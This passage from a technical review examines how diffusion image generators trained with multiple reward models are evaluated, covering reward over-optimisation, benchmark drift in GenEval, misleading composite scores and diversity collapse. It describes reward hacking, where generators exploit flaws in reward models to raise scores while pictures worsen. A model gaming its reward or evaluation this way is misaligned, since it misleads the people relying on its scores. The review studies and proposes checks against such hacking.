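and $C$ does not appear in it. Training makes exactly the same updates whether $C$ is 0.34, 0.26 or a million. A target would matter with a squared loss, $(C-R)^2$, whose gradient shrinks as the reward approaches $C$ and changes sign beyond it.

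The third assumption is that a picture scoring above the limit must be bad. This is largely true by definition, because Ba and colleagues define the limit as the highest score among acceptable pictures. The proof also requires the assumption that training can reach the unacceptable pictures above it.

The argument is still partly right, because an ordinary reward loss has no stopping point, so training keeps raising the score for the pebble after good pictures have nothing more to gain. GRPO doesn't solve this either. It compares pictures within each prompt, which cancels the different score levels, but it also divides by the spread, which still produces full-sized advantages when all the pebble pictures are close to the limit.

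The experiments by Ba and colleagues give little support to the idea that separate targets are enough. One comparison method gave each prompt its own target for each reward and used squared errors, so the targets did affect the gradient. After training, 28.3% of its pictures beat the base model's on both of the rewards they consider most reliable, compared with 29.5% for the best weighted sum without separate targets.

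### Which rewards count as weak

Ba and colleagues also blame weak rewards. They judge a reward model's strength by how often it predicts which of two pictures people choose. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP, the two they class as strong, 88% each. ICT, HP and one of the two datasets in this test come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

The training run doesn't follow this ranking closely. HPS was the first reward the method removed for damaging the pictures, at step 200, while the less accurate CLIP lasted until step 600. In a separate check on one prompt, human experts saw damage from HPS starting at step 200. If the model was exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen, but its average fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. Over the same period, the score from ICT, one of the strong rewards, rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

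Accuracy on a fixed test can also be a poor guide to how well a reward works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges to provide the reward. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered at once produced the better writer, as rated by a larger judge.

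In one pair of runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the writer trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961. The larger judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared errors with the non-reasoning judges, which came out ahead. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result suggests that rewards should not be chosen by test accuracy alone, because a fixed test contains few of the strange outputs that a model will produce during training.

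### Moving pictures towards each prompt's best

The method that Ba and colleagues propose gives each prompt its own targets and drops rewards that go wrong:

1. Before training, generate 50 pictures for each prompt, score them on CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP, and keep only those on the prompt's Pareto front.
2. During training, generate new pictures and find those that the front dominates.
3. Match these pictures to points on the front by *optimal transport*, which looks for the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is the squared distance between its scores.
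4. Update the model to reduce that cost. This requires differentiating through the reward models, so it doesn't work directly with a black-box check such as GenEval.
5. Every 100 steps, have GPT-4o inspect sample pictures for signs of damage typical of each reward. If it finds any, remove the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
6. Once only the strong rewards remain and training is stable, replace the fixed targets with the best pictures from the current batch.

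Suppose two new pictures score (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) on two rewards, and the front contains the targets (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7). Matching them in order gives a total squared distance of 0.26, while the opposite pairing gives 0.50. The method therefore chooses the first pairing, which raises both of each picture's scores and keeps each picture stronger on the same reward as before.

When the targets are fixed, training has nothing left to improve in a picture that reaches the front, so optimisation has the stopping point it otherwise lacks. The last stage lacks this protection because its targets rise with the model's own best scores, so it relies on ICT and HP being hard to exploit.

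Ten people compared the results with those of other methods, judging how well each picture matched its prompt and how good it looked. Ba and colleagues report using 300 prompts and showing each pair of pictures in random order. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

| Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | 76.3% |
| Training on HP alone | 61.3% |
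| Training on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Merging four single-reward models | 74.2% |
| A weighted sum of all four rewards | 79.6% |
| Separate targets for each prompt, weighted sum | 73.1% |
| Separate targets for each prompt, squared errors | 68.8% |

This is stronger evidence than reward scores because people judged the pictures. But the sample may be smaller than it seems. Every published percentage matches a whole number of wins out of 93, and none matches a whole number out of 300. With 93 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so the win over HP alone is only just distinguishable from chance.

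Training on HP alone came closest to the method's results, well ahead of the weighted sum of all four rewards. Much of the method's advantage may therefore come from dropping CLIP and HPS, which the weighted sum kept throughout. Training on a plain weighted sum of only ICT and HP would test this, but Ba and colleagues do not report such a run.

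## What reported benchmark gains can hide

Most results tables give one average per score for a single checkpoint of each model. These averages can all rise while the pictures get worse. When Zhao and colleagues solved for the reward coefficients at every step, visual artefacts appeared late in training even though the average rewards were still improving.

### When the training reward is also the test

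Liang and colleagues report their joint-training results only as scores on the three rewards they trained on. These scores show that the optimiser works, but they can't reveal over-optimisation, because a reward rises whether the outputs improve or the model exploits a flaw in the reward.

Zhao and colleagues report eight scores and write that MARBLE ranks first on four held-out ones. One of these is HPSv2.1, but they trained on HPSv2. HPSv2.1 is at best a newer version of the same scorer, and it may be the one they used, since the DiffusionNFT code they built on uses HPSv2.1 as a reward. MARBLE also leads on the other three (aesthetics, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), though it beats staged training by only 0.04 on ImageReward and 0.03 on UnifiedReward.

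A score that wasn't used in training can still be weak evidence of improvement if it has the same errors as the reward. CLIPScore, PickScore and the aesthetics predictor all use CLIP, and both PickScore and HPSv2.1 were trained on human preference data. Suppose training makes the pictures worse by 1 point but also adds garish colours, which inflate the reward by 3 points and a related score by 2, but don't affect an unrelated score. The reward then rises by 2 points and the related score by 1, while the unrelated score falls by 1.

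| | Change in quality | Change in error | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Related held-out score | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Unrelated held-out score | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A rise in a related score is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears if both scores depend on the same model. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) takes a rise in CLIPScore as evidence that a GenEval gain did not come from reward hacking, but GenEval itself uses CLIP to identify colours (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, *GenEval 2*, 2025). PickScore fell slightly late in the same training. *Reward Score Matching* attributes this to GenEval favouring simple pictures that its detector recognises easily, which sounds a lot like over-optimisation.

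The choice of held-out scores can also hide losses. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), Flow-GRPO training on text rendering raised OCR accuracy from 0.45 to 0.96, but four of five quality and preference scores fell on a separate set of prompts. Reporting only the fifth, which rose, would have hidden those losses.

### Adding scores in different units

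Liang and colleagues also add up the three scores and report the total. These are the results for joint training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 0.2772 | 0.3130 | 0.9241 | 1.5143 |
| GRPO | 0.2803 | 0.3392 | 0.7705 | 1.3927 |
| Difference | −0.0031 | −0.0262 | +0.1536 | +0.1216 |

(GRPO's three scores actually add up to 1.3900, so PPO's lead should be 0.1243.)

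PPO has a higher total than GRPO only because of its GenEval score. It scores lower on the other two rewards, but these vary over much narrower ranges, so they hardly affect the sum. If PPO lost its entire HPS gain from training, about 0.138, its total would still be only 0.014 below GRPO's.

The units also decide the winner. Some papers multiply CLIPScore by 100. With that change, GRPO's total is 29.14 and PPO's is 28.96.

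A fairer comparison divides each gain by the gain PPO achieved when it trained on that reward alone. PPO then reaches 66% on CLIPScore, 73% on HPS and 93% on GenEval, an average of 77.4%. GRPO reaches 70%, 87% and 73%, an average of 76.8%. The two methods are practically tied on average, though GRPO does better on CLIPScore and HPS, and PPO does better on GenEval. This average also depends on a choice of weights, but the choice is explicit, since each reward counts equally.

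### Composites that depend on the other models

The scores are in different units, so Zhao and colleagues standardise each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation across the 11 models in their table. A model's composite is the average of its eight standardised scores. MARBLE's composite is 1.116, compared with 1.015 for the DiffusionNFT model that Zheng and colleagues trained in stages.

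The standard deviations depend on which models are in the table, so removing a weak model can change the order of the strong ones:

| Models in the comparison | MARBLE | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Without the untrained, unguided model | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Also without the weighted-sum model | 1.17 | 1.26 |

The two removed models have the lowest PickScores and CLIPScores in the table. Including them widens the spread of those scores, which makes MARBLE's deficits smaller when measured in standard deviations. MARBLE's PickScore is 0.97 below that of staged training, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations with all 11 models and 2.0 with the remaining nine. Removing the two models also increases MARBLE's CLIPScore deficit from 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, but barely changes its lead on aesthetics.

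How badly a third model does should not influence the choice between MARBLE and staged training. A fixed scale, such as each score's gain over one agreed starting model divided by an agreed range, would remove that influence.

### Averages that hide the prompts that got worse

An average score can rise because the model improves a lot on a few prompts. Ba and colleagues propose two measures that count prompts instead. The *Joint Domination Rate* (JDR) is the share of prompts for which the trained model's picture scores higher than the original model's on every reward. The *Joint Collapse Rate* (JCR) is the share for which it scores lower on every reward.

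Here are some invented changes in two rewards after training:

| Prompt | Preference | Prompt match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | +0.06 | +0.10 | Better on both |
| Portrait | +0.05 | −0.01 | Mixed |
| Shop sign | +0.04 | −0.02 | Mixed |
| Red bicycle | −0.01 | −0.02 | Worse on both |
| Grey pebble | −0.02 | −0.01 | Worse on both |
| **Average** | **+0.024** | **+0.008** | |

Both averages rise, but 40% of prompts get worse on every measure (the JCR) and 20% get better on every measure (the JDR).

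Ba and colleagues report these rates, in per cent, against the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo:

| Training | JDR, ICT and HP | JDR, all four rewards | JCR, all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT alone | 20.59 | 7.66 | 10.17 |
| CLIP alone | 23.77 | 8.09 | 9.07 |
| HP alone | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 |
| Best weighted sum by JCR | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 |
| Their method | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

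If the two pictures for a prompt differed only at random and the rewards were unrelated, each reward would have an even chance of being higher. The JDR and JCR would then each be 25% for two rewards and 6.25% for four, by chance alone. Positively correlated rewards would raise all these figures.

The rates are useful because they can reveal losses that averages hide. The model trained on ICT alone raised its average score on three of the four rewards, but more prompts got worse on all four rewards than got better on all four.

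The method of Ba and colleagues also does well on these rates, but some of its leads mean little. The JDR for ICT and HP favours it because those are the two rewards it kept until the end. On JCR, it leads the best weighted sum by 0.18 percentage points, or three of the 1,632 test prompts.

Their CLIP results are harder to interpret. The average score rose from 0.3372 to 0.3534, but scores improved on only 43.63% of prompts. The model trained on HPS alone also has a higher CLIP average than the untrained model, although its scores improved on only 37.07% of prompts. Either scores improved a great deal on a minority of prompts, or the untrained model's average was measured in a different set-up.

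JDR and JCR ignore the size of a change, so a drop of 0.0001 in a reward counts as much as a large one. Both are also calculated from the rewards themselves, so if a model starts producing garish colours that all four reward models score highly, JDR goes up.

### How well the scores agree with people

The 20 people who rated picture quality for Zhao and colleagues also rated how well each picture matched its prompt, without knowing which model had made the picture. The average ratings for prompt match, out of 5, were 3.60 for the weighted sum, 4.26 for staged training and 4.63 for MARBLE, the same order as for quality.

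Zhao and colleagues then measured how closely each automatic score tracked the ratings. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals, assuming 90 pictures (30 from each model) with one average rating each.

| Score | Correlation with rated quality | Plausible range | Correlation with rated prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Aesthetics | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.53 | 0.33 |
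| UnifiedReward | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.43 | 0.39 |
| ImageReward | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.35 |
| PickScore | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 | 0.26 |
| CLIPScore | 0.00 | −0.21 to 0.21 | 0.09 |

HPS is clearly ahead, but the study is too small to rank most of the others. More raters would make each picture's rating more precise without adding any pictures. Zhao and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

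Pooling the three models may also inflate the correlation for HPS. HPS ranks the models in the same order as the quality ratings do, so its correlation could be high even if it were poor at separating good MARBLE pictures from bad ones. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would show whether this is the case. Pooling may instead lower the correlation for PickScore, which, unlike the quality ratings, ranks staged training first.

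CLIPScore measures prompt match, so its correlation of 0.09 with rated prompt match is more worrying than its zero correlation with quality.

A high correlation on one set of pictures doesn't make a score safe to optimise. HPS did little better than chance in the defect test by Hong and colleagues. Raters may care more about colour and composition than about a bent tennis racket, and a model in training can produce many more of those than appeared in the study's 90 pictures.

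### A benchmark that drifts

Programmed checks can become less accurate as image generators change. When the *GenEval* benchmark came out in 2023, its results agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators and 23,226 human annotations. These are some of the scores without prompt rewriting, in per cent:

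| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval now scores recent models too low and ranks some of them in the wrong order. It scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, although people rate Gemini slightly higher. The main cause is that GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, an older collection of photographs. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. In one example, the detector labels a newer model's correctly drawn dining table as a bench.

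This drift can make gains from reinforcement learning misleading, even though it doesn't inflate scores. Suppose people would accept 77% of a model's pictures, but GenEval passes only 70%, all of which people would accept. Training could raise the GenEval score by seven points just by teaching the model to draw tables the way they look in COCO. Kamath and colleagues didn't test models trained on GenEval, so nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

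*EPIC* (2026) gives another sign of drift. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the paper's pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. It didn't re-examine the pictures GenEval had passed. Wrongly passed pictures matter more for a model trained on GenEval, because a model that exploits GenEval's errors produces pictures of this kind.

Over-optimisation can then occur in addition to the drift. *GDRO* (2026) tracked the ordinary GenEval score of a Flow-GRPO run and a version of that score corrected for reward hacking. Between steps 680 and 920, the ordinary score rose from 0.852 to 0.893 while the corrected one fell from 0.476 to 0.464. By step 920, the pictures were almost flat drawings. *DenseGRPO* (2026) likewise found that better object counts sometimes came with lower image quality.

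GenEval 2 has harder prompts, with up to ten separate requirements each. Human raters found that the best model met every requirement for only 35.8% of the prompts. The benchmark's automatic scorer uses a vision-language model to check each requirement separately, and its scores matched human judgements better than scores from a single question about the whole prompt. But vision-language judges also drift. With the single question, scores from each of the three judges that Kamath and colleagues tested matched human judgements less well on generators released after the judge.

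### Pictures that all look alike

A metric that scores each picture separately can't detect that a model keeps making the same one. Suppose four varied pictures of a giraffe score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. A model that makes the last one four times raises the average from 0.315 to 0.33, and each picture is fine on its own. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes models that produce nearly identical faces and viewpoints.

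*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a perfect reward can cause this. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the same exponential form as the update behind the covariance law. It multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales. If two pictures start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.32 and 0.30, the better one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.01$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.002$.

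They measured diversity in several ways. *DreamSim diversity* is the typical visual difference between pictures, as measured by a neural network. *Generalized recall* measures how much of the original model's range the new model still covers. The *Vendi score* is the effective number of distinct pictures. Four completely different pictures score 4, two pairs of duplicates score 2, and four copies of one picture score 1.

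These results come from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, with the reward rescaled to between 0 and 1. DRIFT, the paper's own method, adds a reward for differing from the other pictures in the group.

| Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 39.1 |
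| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 44.0 |

GRPO halved the effective number of pictures, and the KL penalty helped only a little. A table of quality scores would not show either effect. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, training the same base model with Flow-GRPO on PickScore raised all five quality and preference scores.

Diversity measures also have weaknesses. DRIFT uses DreamSim diversity as a training reward, so the other measures are better evidence of how diverse its pictures are. Broken pictures can also score well on diversity because they can look very different from one another, which is why Liu and colleagues cap the diversity reward. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) therefore checks separately for lost diversity and unrecognisable content.

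### Checks that would expose the problem

Plotting every reward and held-out score throughout training takes little extra computation, since training already computes the rewards. The curves show when one score starts to fall while another rises, as in the *GDRO* run. They miss any fault that all the scores share, and small dips may be noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, the standard error of a single checkpoint's score is about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Using four pictures per prompt roughly halves these errors.

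Researchers could publish every score for every prompt, ideally with the pictures. This requires only storage and lets readers calculate the JDR, the JCR or the average of the worst tenth. With one picture per prompt, these figures depend heavily on chance. A reliable list of damaged prompts needs several pictures for each, which multiplies the computation needed to generate and score them.

Held-out scores should depend on different data and different models from the rewards, and at least one should compare several pictures for the same prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* adds a second judge from another model family and asks four yes/no questions about visual styles that the prompt didn't request. Running a judge with 38 billion parameters on every picture takes extra compute, and that judge can still miss the same faults as the first.

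Ba and colleagues use GPT-4o for inspections during training. These inspections are cheaper, at $0.015 each, and their results matched human experts' judgements on 90.5% of 200 test samples. But GPT-4o's instructions describe only known faults, so it may be worse at finding new ones.

Human ratings of the final model can show that it beats the original, but not whether it was even better 500 steps earlier. Raters need to compare pictures from several checkpoints without knowing which came later. Detecting a 60% preference with reasonable reliability takes about 200 prompts per comparison, so comparing five checkpoints with the original takes about 1,000 judgments, even with one rater per pair. Many studies are far smaller. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used 30 prompts and one annotator, who was also an author, for its human evaluation. Raters who see one picture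 at a time will also miss lost diversity, so some comparisons should show a grid of pictures for the same prompt.

Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the results favours those that scored well by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. Researchers could instead decide in advance to stop training once rated quality has fallen by a set margin at two checkpoints in a row, and to report the last checkpoint before the fall.

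Using a held-out score to decide when to stop training usually means accepting a lower reward. In the *GDRO* run, stopping at step 680 would have given up 0.04 on GenEval and saved about 90 GPU-hours. Faults that the score doesn't measure can still go unnoticed. Once a score has been used to decide when to stop, it is no longer fully held out, so the final comparison needs new prompts and a measure that wasn't used in that decision.
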